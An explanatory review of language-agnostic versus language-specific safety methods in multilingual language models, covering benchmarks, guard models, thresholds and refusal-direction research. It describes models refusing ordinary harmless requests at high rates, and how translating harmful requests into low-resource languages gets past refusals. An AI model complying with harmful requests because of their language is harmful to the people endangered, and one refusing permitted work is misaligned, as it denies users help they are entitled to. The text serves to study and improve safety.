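# One safety method for all languages, or one for each: language-agnostic and language-specific safety in multilingual language models

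## Multilingual models, safety methods and the gap between languages

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages using a single network trained on text in all of them. Its developers then train it further, mostly in English, to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. As a result, a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Bengali, as researchers have repeatedly found since 2023.

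### How one model comes to handle many languages

Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The model receives a passage of text and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the true continuation slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It learns to write Hindi in the same process, because some of the passages are in Hindi.

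The amount of text varies greatly between languages. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data has "always been biased towards English content". In an early 2026 crawl, 41.06% of pages were in English, 5.98% in German, 0.65% in Arabic and 0.010% in Tagalog, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a proficiency test for 30 languages from the language-services company RWS. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the Philippine web is largely in English.

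Developers then filter and reweight the web text they use, so the mix of languages in a model's training data can be more or less uneven than in the crawl. GPT-3's pretraining text was 92.65% English and less than 0.01% Bengali, according to *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023). FineWeb-2, a collection of non-English web text used to train the open model Apertus, is more evenly distributed, but six languages still make up about 60% of its documents, according to figures in *Apertus* (2025).

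Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which range from a fragment of a character to a whole word. All languages share one fixed vocabulary of tokens. Frequent strings get a place in it, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a Bengali word may be split into many. The tokenization premium is the number of tokens in another language divided by the number in English, averaged over pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Shan, a language of Myanmar, has a premium of 19 with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The premium for a language can vary widely between tokenizers. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of the open models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A high premium makes inputs longer and leaves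 less room for context.

After the tokenizer, the same weights process every language. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it. The list at a given layer is the activation at that layer. Because the weights are shared, behavior the model learned in English, including refusal, may also work in Bengali if a request produces similar activations in both languages, but may not if the activations differ.

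Models tend to perform better in languages with a larger share of the web. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and quality closely tracked the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight line). The penalty for low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive model releases. Models did much worse at spotting grammatical errors. On sentences that linguists had picked for their difficulty, the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can thus write a usable answer in a language while missing its finer points. This is a safety risk because cues that should trigger a refusal may have no effect, while the answer may still be good enough to do harm.

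### How developers teach a model to refuse

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. The most direct of several ways to change this is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good written answers. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals or safe advice, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable.

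Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to a request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict these marks, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and changes the language model's weights so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. It measures that gain against a frozen copy of the model from before the training, which discourages the model from drifting far from what it could already do.

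Steering changes a language model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The refusal direction is usually computed by subtracting the model's average activations on a list of harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding some multiple of this direction at a chosen layer makes a refusal more likely. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the answer or both and labels them safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding system can block what it flags.

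Each of these methods needs material in some language, such as written answers, ranked pairs, lists of requests or labelled texts. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies out of roughly 1,500 records and concluded that researchers designed most safety methods for English, around large annotated datasets that most languages lack. A developer who wants to protect Yoruba speakers can either produce the material in Yoruba or hope the English material also works in Yoruba.

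### How researchers count refusals

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in one language. The model refuses 80 of the harmful requests, gives a harmful answer to 12, and replies to the other 8 with something irrelevant or unintelligible. Its harmful refusal rate is 80% and its unsafe response rate is 12%. If it also refuses 5 of the harmless requests, its harmless refusal rate is 5%.

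Refusals and unsafe answers do not add up to 100 because 8 replies were muddled. Such replies matter most in languages that the model handles badly, where a low unsafe response rate may reflect incompetence more than caution. The harmless refusal rate is needed because a model can also avoid unsafe answers by refusing too much. A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless.

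### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and few tools, but they use different cutoffs. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides one common classification, which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. It uses the number of labelled datasets for each language in two large catalogues, and the number of Wikipedia pages in that language as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

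| Class | Data available | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | some text, almost no labels | Fijian, Navajo | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | a few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | strong web presence, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
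| 5 | much of both | English, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The other measure is a language's share of Common Crawl. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%.

The labels do not always match. Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource. Arabic is medium-resource by its web share, but Burkert and colleagues put it in their top tier because the leading laboratories invest in it. The measures behind the labels are also inexact. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists, and Common Crawl is a better one if the language identification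 is right. But Burkert and colleagues think the crawl's identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

A single scale also doesn't show which resource a language lacks. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, argue that Persian has plenty of text but an uneven supply of labels. One Persian corpus holds 72.9 billion tokens, and Persian accounted for 0.70% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl, against 40.58% for English. Preference data, which preference training requires, remain scarce, so Persian may be worse off for safety than its share of web pages suggests.

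### The gap since 2023

The first reports of a safety gap between languages appeared in 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 almost never gave harmful answers in English but often gave them in low-resource languages.

Deng and colleagues compared the safety of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Their test set, MultiJail, consists of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages, three from each level. Both models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English prompts. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate averaged 4.34% in the high-resource languages and 14.92% in the low-resource ones, and GPT-4's averaged 3.60% and 10.16%.

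These averages hide large differences between languages in the same tier. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali was 28.25%, which implies that the other low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8%, less than the medium-resource average of about 11%. Resource level therefore predicts risk only loosely, and one language with a high rate can raise the average for its whole tier. Someone who is free to choose the language can use the one in which the model is weakest, so the model is about as safe as it is in that language. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 44.76% of the prompts, and GPT-4 did so for 27.30%.

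Wang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, XSafety, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, and ran it on four models of the time. Every model did worse in every other language than in English. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.0% in English to an average of 15.9% in the other languages, and that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 10.3% to 18.7%. ChatGPT's lead over PaLM-2 therefore shrank from about nine points to about three, as one would expect if ChatGPT's additional safety work had been mostly in English. ChatGPT also did badly in some languages with plenty of text. Its rate in Japanese, a class 5 language, was 21.0%, higher than its 18.3% in Hindi.

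Some of the gap between languages in XSafety comes from how it was measured. ChatGPT judged the answers after Google Translate had put them into English. When human annotators checked a sample of ChatGPT's answers, the unsafe rate for Hindi dropped from 13.6% to 9.3%, while the English rate barely changed (2.0% to 2.3%). This reduced the gap between Hindi and English by over a third, from 11.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

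Gaikwad (2026) reports a small, more recent replication in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. He machine-translated 75 prompts from HarmBench, a standard English collection of harmful requests, into five languages and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The table shows the number of unsafe answers.

| Language | Standard prompts (50) | Prompts with added context (25) | All (75) |
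|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

That makes 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) in languages other than English, compared with none out of 75 in English. Gaikwad also ran 25 prompts about copyright but left them out because they turned out to measure ability. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not do so in Yoruba because it does not write Yoruba well enough.

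Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it should not be taken as more than that. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true English rate of nearly 5%. The significance test (p = 0.0013) treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 prompts. A small guard model did all the labelling, and no speaker of the languages checked its labels. The tested model is also older and far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Results from one model cannot show how common the gap is, especially as some other models are less safe in English than in other languages. Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the much higher figure that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and suggests that safety training has improved since then. It may have, but the comparison cannot show this because the two studies used different models, prompts and counting methods.

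It is unclear whether developers should close the gap with one method for all languages or with many. Wang and colleagues tried a very simple remedy, an English instruction telling ChatGPT to think in English and then reply in the user's language. On three of the harder categories of prompts, the average unsafe response rate across four languages fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The same instruction lowered the rate from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. One could take these results as a reason to look for a better instruction, or another kind of method, that works in every language, or as a sign that Japanese needs a method of its own.

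## What makes a safety method language-specific or language-agnostic

Wang and colleagues' instruction to think in English could be called language-agnostic because its wording was the same for every user. But its effect depended on the user's language. It changed little for people who already wrote in English, while it sent everyone else's requests through a second language.

A mitigation is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output, such as training, editing weights, steering or filtering. It is language-specific if its developer made some part of it separately for one language. It is language-agnostic if the developer applies it in the same form to every language and made no part of it for any one of them. All training text is in some language, so whether training data are language-specific depends on whom the developer intends them to protect. Refusals written in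 English are not language-specific if the developer relies on them for every language, even if English speakers end up better protected.

A practical way to classify a safety method is by what its developer would have to make to add one more language. A method that needs nothing new is language-agnostic. Most real methods have some parts that need nothing new and others that need a good deal.

### Five respects in which a method can depend on language

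| Respect | Language-specific example | Language-agnostic example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yoruba speakers write refusals to Yoruba requests | Developers train on English refusals and rely on them everywhere |
| Weights | Fine-tuning changes the parts of the network tied to Yoruba | Fine-tuning changes parts that all languages use |
| Decision threshold | A filter blocks Yoruba text that scores above 0.6 and English text above 0.8 | The filter blocks any text that scores above 0.8 |
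| Definition of harm | Each language has its own list of forbidden content | One list covers every language |
| Route | A translator turns Yoruba into English before the filter reads it | The filter reads every request as the user wrote it |

A method can fall between the two options in each row. Most safety training needs both requests and good answers in each target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses only requests, in many languages, to transfer the safe behaviour a model already has in English to a language such as Javanese. Adding a language still takes requests in that language, but nobody has to write or check the answers.

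Two methods that edit part of a single network's weights show a similar contrast in how they choose that part. Soteria, described in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), finds components tied to a particular language and tunes only about 3% of the model's parameters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) instead fine-tunes components that support refusal in several languages at once, and reports gains in languages that were not used in the fine-tuning.

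*LASA* (2026), short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, ties safety training to the model's internal representation of meaning, which languages largely share, so that what the model learns about safety in high-resource languages carries over to others. The method is language-agnostic but not neutral, because it takes its judgement of what is harmful from the high-resource training data and applies it to every language.

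### Hard cases

In 2024 Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab, released Aya, a model for 101 languages. *Aya Model* (2024) describes how Aya's developers machine-translated existing collections of harmful prompts into the languages the collections did not cover, which gave them 1,360 training prompts per language. An early version of Aya wrote a reply to each prompt, guided by a machine-translated safety instruction. The developers then fine-tuned the model on the prompts and replies, without the instruction. In English, Arabic and Hindi, human annotators found that the share of harmful answers to held-out prompts fell from 89–90% to 4–11%. The developers doubted the quality of some of the translations, so they used them only for training and tested just 11 languages.

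It is hard to say whether this is one method or a hundred. The training data are language-specific, since each added language needs another 1,360 prompts and replies, but the definition of harm is language-agnostic, because every language gets the same list of harms. Translation cannot add a local harm, one that people recognise only with knowledge of a particular culture, history or place. Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Translating Safety* that translation may also strip a test prompt of its harmful intent or make it meaningless. Multilingual filters have the same limitation, since their training data rely substantially on machine-translated English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The number of languages a filter supports therefore implies little about the range of harms it covers.

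Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, try to add the local content automatically. They replace the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks in the target language. Some of the fillings are generic, while others come from a "cultural card" that lists groups, organisations and events relevant to speakers of that language. This makes the data language-specific, and the definition of harm partly so. But a single model wrote all the cards, from a prompt that the researchers had refined on a few languages they knew. A second model checked the cards, but anything about a culture that neither model has learned will be missing. The researchers produced prompts in up to 60 languages. Safety experts who spoke 11 of them rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, which is encouraging but covers only those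 11.

Another difficulty is that a single cutoff can produce different error rates in different languages. Suppose a detector scores every request for harmfulness, and a developer wants it to block at most 5% of harmless requests. The developer can set a cutoff for each language using harmless text in that language, or pool the harmless text of all languages and set one cutoff. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) defines these two options for detectors of watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that identify machine-written text. With 1,000 harmless requests each in English and Sinhala, a pooled cutoff allows 100 false alarms in total. If Sinhala requests tend to score lower, 90 of these might be in English and 10 in Sinhala. The false-alarm rate in English would then be 9%, and the detector would miss more of the harmful requests in Sinhala.

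The suitable cutoff can differ widely between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied systems that act on a model's answer only if the model's confidence is high enough, though not safety filters. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, the cutoff that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. With a cutoff of 0.9 for every language, the system built on the model gpt-6-luna acted on 72% of its correct answers in English and 51% in Swahili.

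Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found lower harmfulness scores in low-resource languages and recalibrated a shared classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in each. Almost everything in their method is language-agnostic except the threshold and those 64 examples, so adding a language takes little data. But the method works only if harmful and harmless requests get different scores. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the separation is worse in languages with fewer resources.

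A developer can also keep one set of rules and train a separate classifier for each language. Aziz and colleagues did this as a comparison. They trained a guard model called OMNIGuard on high-resource languages, then fine-tuned it separately for each low-resource one. All the versions learned the same distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so only the weights were language-specific.

Qwen3Guard is a single guard model with one set of rules for 119 languages and dialects. Its developers translated their safety data into only 15 additional languages, and Chinese and English make up almost half of the data, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Most of the 119 languages may therefore have had little or no safety data of their own.

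Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the guard has a "controversial" label, which lets an operator adjust how strict the guard is but does not add any harm that the shared rules leave out. The operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and can choose a different mode for each language. Qwen Team created the label by training versions of the classifier on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marking the cases on which they disagreed. Because these versions differed in how cautious they were and did not represent particular cultures, switching modes is much like moving a threshold.

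Any language-specific part also requires the system to identify the language first. This is difficult when people mix languages within a sentence (code-switching) or type Arabic in Latin letters (Arabizi). *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 300 publications, reports that both can defeat safety training. It cites an experiment by Al Ghanim and colleagues (2024) in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when the input was in Arabizi.

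A system with one threshold for Arabic and another for English might well treat Arabizi as English. A system with separate Hindi and English thresholds could apply both to a sentence that is half Hindi and half English, and refuse if the score exceeds either, but people who code-switch would then get more false refusals than people who don't. Making a separate component for every mixture is impractical, since 20 languages form 190 pairs. A language-agnostic method has the advantage of not having to choose which language's component to apply, but it can still fail on Arabizi if training has not connected that spelling with what the model learned about harm.

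Sometimes a safety method should adapt to the user's location rather than their language. Qwen3Guard's rules include a category for non-violent illegal acts, such as unauthorised drug production, but what the law authorises depends on where the user is. English is an official language in both Canada, where adults can legally buy cannabis, and Singapore, where they cannot. A separate rulebook for each language would give English speakers in both countries the same rules. It would also give Hindi and Tamil speakers in India different rules, although India, whose constitution lists 22 languages, has one national penal code.

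Social norms cross language boundaries in the same way, so a method can be language-agnostic and still be specific to a place. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia also use as an insult for people of Asian descent whom they see as having adopted Western values. A rule for that region might catch the insult, while a rule for English in general would mostly flag references to the fruit.

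### What "serving all languages" could mean

Two developers who agree on how a method depends on language may still disagree about whether it serves everyone. They could judge it by its average safety across languages, its safety in the language it serves worst, how much its safety varies between languages, or how well its answers fit local norms.

Yong and colleagues show that the choice can change which model ranks first. They took the scores that Wang and colleagues had published for four models from 2022 and 2023 and listed each model's lowest score alongside them. Each score is the percentage of answers that were not harmful. The models are long out of date, so the example is useful only for its arithmetic.

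| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 91.9 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 89.4 |
| French | 86.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| Russian | 87.5 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| German | 85.3 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Arabic | 90.8 | 82.6 | no score | 43.4 |
| Hindi | 81.7 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 36.8 |
| Spanish | 91.5 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 88.8 |
| Japanese | 79.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 60.2 |
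| Bengali | 62.6 | 78.1 | no score | 18.4 |
| **Average** | 85.56 | 82.17 | 77.53 | 69.32 |
| **Worst language** | 62.6 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 18.4 |

ChatGPT has the best average, but PaLM-2 does best when each model is judged by its worst language. An average helps estimate total harm if it weights languages by how much people use them, which this one does not. The worst case matters more to a Bengali speaker, and to anyone worried about attackers who can choose which language to use. Vicuna's average is 69, even though more than four in five of its Bengali answers were harmful.

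The worst-case standard depends heavily on which languages the testers include, so a model can look good because they left out the languages it handles badly. Without Bengali, ChatGPT would beat PaLM-2 on both standards, with an average of 88.1 against 82.6 and a worst score of 79.0 against 70.1. Llama-2, which has no scores for Arabic and Bengali, has a slightly better worst score than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT did better in all eight languages in which both have scores.

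A stricter standard is to require equal rates across languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023), following Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), defines linguistic fairness as zero variance between a model's losses (a measure of its errors) in different languages. None of the four models is close to zero variance on safety, but PaLM-2 again does better, with a variance of about 27 in its scores compared with about 87 for ChatGPT.

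A model can perform equally across languages by performing badly in all of them. Before its safety training, Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of the test prompts in English, Arabic and Hindi. Filters show the same problem. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is best). LlamaGuard3 scored 50.0 in English and 46.6 in Arabic, while WildGuard scored 93.9 and 17.3. LlamaGuard3 is far more consistent across these two languages, but a French speaker would be better off with WildGuard, which scored 74.8 in French against LlamaGuard3's 49.4.

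Developers also need to apply these standards to harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several open models on harmful prompts translated into dozens of languages, along with harmless prompts built from the same templates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the harmful prompts on average but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B had the same unsafe response rate but refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts. Some of those refusals may be defensible, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, but this applies to both models and does not explain the difference between them.

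Fit with local norms is another kind of standard, because it changes what counts as a correct answer. If people in two countries have good reason to expect different answers to the same request, identical refusal rates would be a defect. To measure fit, researchers need judgements from people who know the place, and these are expensive. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case, so that every language meets a basic level of safety, and studying thresholds that adapt to each language's cultural context. The two could work together if the basic level covered harms recognised everywhere, such as help with building a bomb, and adaptive thresholds covered the rest. A method with a single definition of harm could do well on the average, the worst case and equality, but it could not fit conflicting norms.

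The claim that "language-agnostic safety works" is too vague to test, because a method can be agnostic in one respect and specific in another. If the recalibrated classifier of Aziz and colleagues succeeds, for example, supporters of a shared method can credit the classifier, and supporters of local methods can credit the threshold. A testable claim must specify in what respect the method is language-agnostic and what counts as success. For example, one could claim that with a threshold set only on high-resource languages, the system refuses more than 80% of harmful requests in every low-resource language tested, and no more than 5% of harmless requests.

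## Whether models represent harm in the same way across languages

The main argument for a language-agnostic method concerns what happens inside the network. The same weights process every language, so a harmful request might produce much the same internal signal in Khmer as in English. In steps, the argument is:

1. The model encodes harmfulness in a form that all languages share.
2. This encoding triggers refusal.
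3. Developers who strengthen the encoding once therefore protect speakers of every language.

LASA, with its focus on shared meaning, relies on reasoning of this kind.

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, researchers have to examine its activations to tell whether it failed to represent the harm or represented it but still didn't refuse. If the activations contain no sign that the request is harmful, the shared encoding does not extend to Khmer, and the model probably needs Khmer training data. If the sign is there, a small adjustment might be enough to make the model refuse.

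### Harmfulness as a direction

An activation in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $N$ of harmless ones. They record the activation $h_k(x)$ at layer $k$ after the last token of each prompt $x$, and subtract one average from the other:

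$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_k(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_k(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The projection score of a new prompt $x$ is $s(x) = h_k(x) \cdot v$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher score means that the prompt lies further towards the harmful side.

If each activation has only two numbers, and the harmless prompts average (1, 2) and the harmful ones (4, 6), then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmless prompt scores 2.2 and the average harmful one 7.2. A new prompt with activation (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the harmful average. Adding $2v$ to an activation raises its score by 2.

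The score measures whether a language's harmful and harmless prompts differ along the direction, but not whether the direction affects refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that steering chat models with this direction makes them refuse even harmless instructions, so the direction is a cause of refusal.

Models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a separate direction for each, and cases in which a model's activations marked a prompt as harmful but the model complied. A difference of averages can mix the two, because the model refuses most of the harmful prompts in the calculation.

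### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended this work beyond English. (They are a different group from the one behind XSafety.) They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages to create a dataset called PolyRefuse. They first measured compliance, the share of 572 harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. They machine-translated the replies into English, and a guard model labelled them. The table gives compliance in percent for six of the 14 languages.

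| Model | English | German | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues then computed refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Interfering with any one of these directions weakened refusal in all the languages, which suggests that one mechanism supports refusal in all of them. The directions were also nearly parallel. They concluded that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably.

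Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts often overlap outside English. This is compatible with a shared direction, because a direction only describes how the two groups differ on average. Individual prompts can vary so much that many harmful ones score lower than many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues blamed this overlap for the failures in other languages. On their account, languages share the direction, but it separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in some languages than in others.

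Before computing a language's direction, they discarded the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. In a language like Yoruba, that would leave only the minority of requests that still trigger something like a refusal. The experiment therefore shows that refusal takes a similar form across languages when it happens, but it provides less evidence about the harmful requests that a model answers, which are the ones a safety method has to address.

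Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. In the classification of Joshi and colleagues, Belarusian is in class 3 and the other two are in class 1, below Yoruba. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

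Adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova reads this as a near-complete effect in Belarusian and a partial one in the other two. That is fair, although in absolute terms the direction prevented more harmful answers in Bashkir (47 per 100 requests) than in Belarusian (23), without using any Bashkir data. The model still answered about two in five harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the method fails if judged by the language it protects least. Ivanova reports results only for harmful requests, so we don't know how many harmless ones the same change would make the model refuse.

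Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusals in any of the languages tested, including Bashkir and Tajik themselves. But a direction computed from Belarusian prompts worked about as well as the English one in most cases. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how reliably the model already refuses in the source language. This makes sense because researchers computing a direction have little refusal to measure in a language in which the model almost never refuses.

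The signal may also be at different layers in different languages. At layer 30, which the experiment used for every language, the cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, which means they were almost at right angles (a similarity of 1 would mean they pointed the same way). But the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. An intervention at one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal that exists at other layers.

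Ivanova tested one model and relied on Google's machine translation. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. If prompts lost their harmful intent in translation, the model would appear to represent harm weakly in that language.

### How much of the English signal remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the African languages Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built LoDNA, a dataset based on an English collection of questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question, then wrote a second version in more natural local phrasing.

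For each language $\ell$ they computed a direction $r_\ell$ in the usual way, as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on safe ones. They then calculated how much of the English direction it contains:

$$\text{retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

If the English direction is (3, 4) and the Twi direction is (2, −1), the numerator is 6 − 4 = 2 and the denominator is 25, so Twi retains 8%. The Twi direction is nearly half as long as the English one but almost perpendicular to it. A language can therefore score low because harmful prompts move the activations less, or because they move them in another direction.

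The next table shows the retained component, in percent, for the corrected translations at layer 16 of three models.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Six of the 12 values are negative, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on the English direction than safe ones did. All the values are below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama, which is 27%. Native speakers who read Llama's answers also judged its Swahili refusals to be relatively good.

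The low values come mostly from the angle between each language's direction and the English one. The cosine similarities that Oppong and colleagues report imply that the directions in the four languages are 28% to 60% as long as the English direction, so they would retain 28% to 60% of it if they pointed the same way. This looks worse for a universal method than a weak signal alone would, because amplifying a signal does not correct its direction.

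Local phrasing made little difference. Swahili in Llama retained 27.7% with the localised prompts, and within each language the directions for translated and localised prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the meaning of both versions but don't connect it to refusal. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation subtracts the same average over safe prompts from both versions, so anything unusual about those prompts pushes both directions the same way.

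The claim that the models understand these requests is also uncertain. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili exchange in which Mistral complied with a request about stolen goods. They call the answer coherent and say the model clearly understood the request. But according to a note on the same example in their appendix, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other. Elsewhere the models repeated themselves, copied the prompt or switched languages. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational, and they did not test whether changing the activations would restore refusals.

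### A signal that is present but too low

Aziz and colleagues did run such tests and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by share of Common Crawl into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The drop was much steeper in Qwen (from 85.6% to 28.8%) than in Gemma (from 94.5% to 70.3%).

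They then computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt in the other languages along it. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance, including in languages where the model almost never refused. In low-resource languages, though, harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource ones, and Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction to restore refusals.

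Scores can rank requests correctly while the model still fails to refuse the harmful ones. Suppose four harmful and four harmless requests get these scores in each language.

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Khmer | 3, 4, 4.5, 6 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 |

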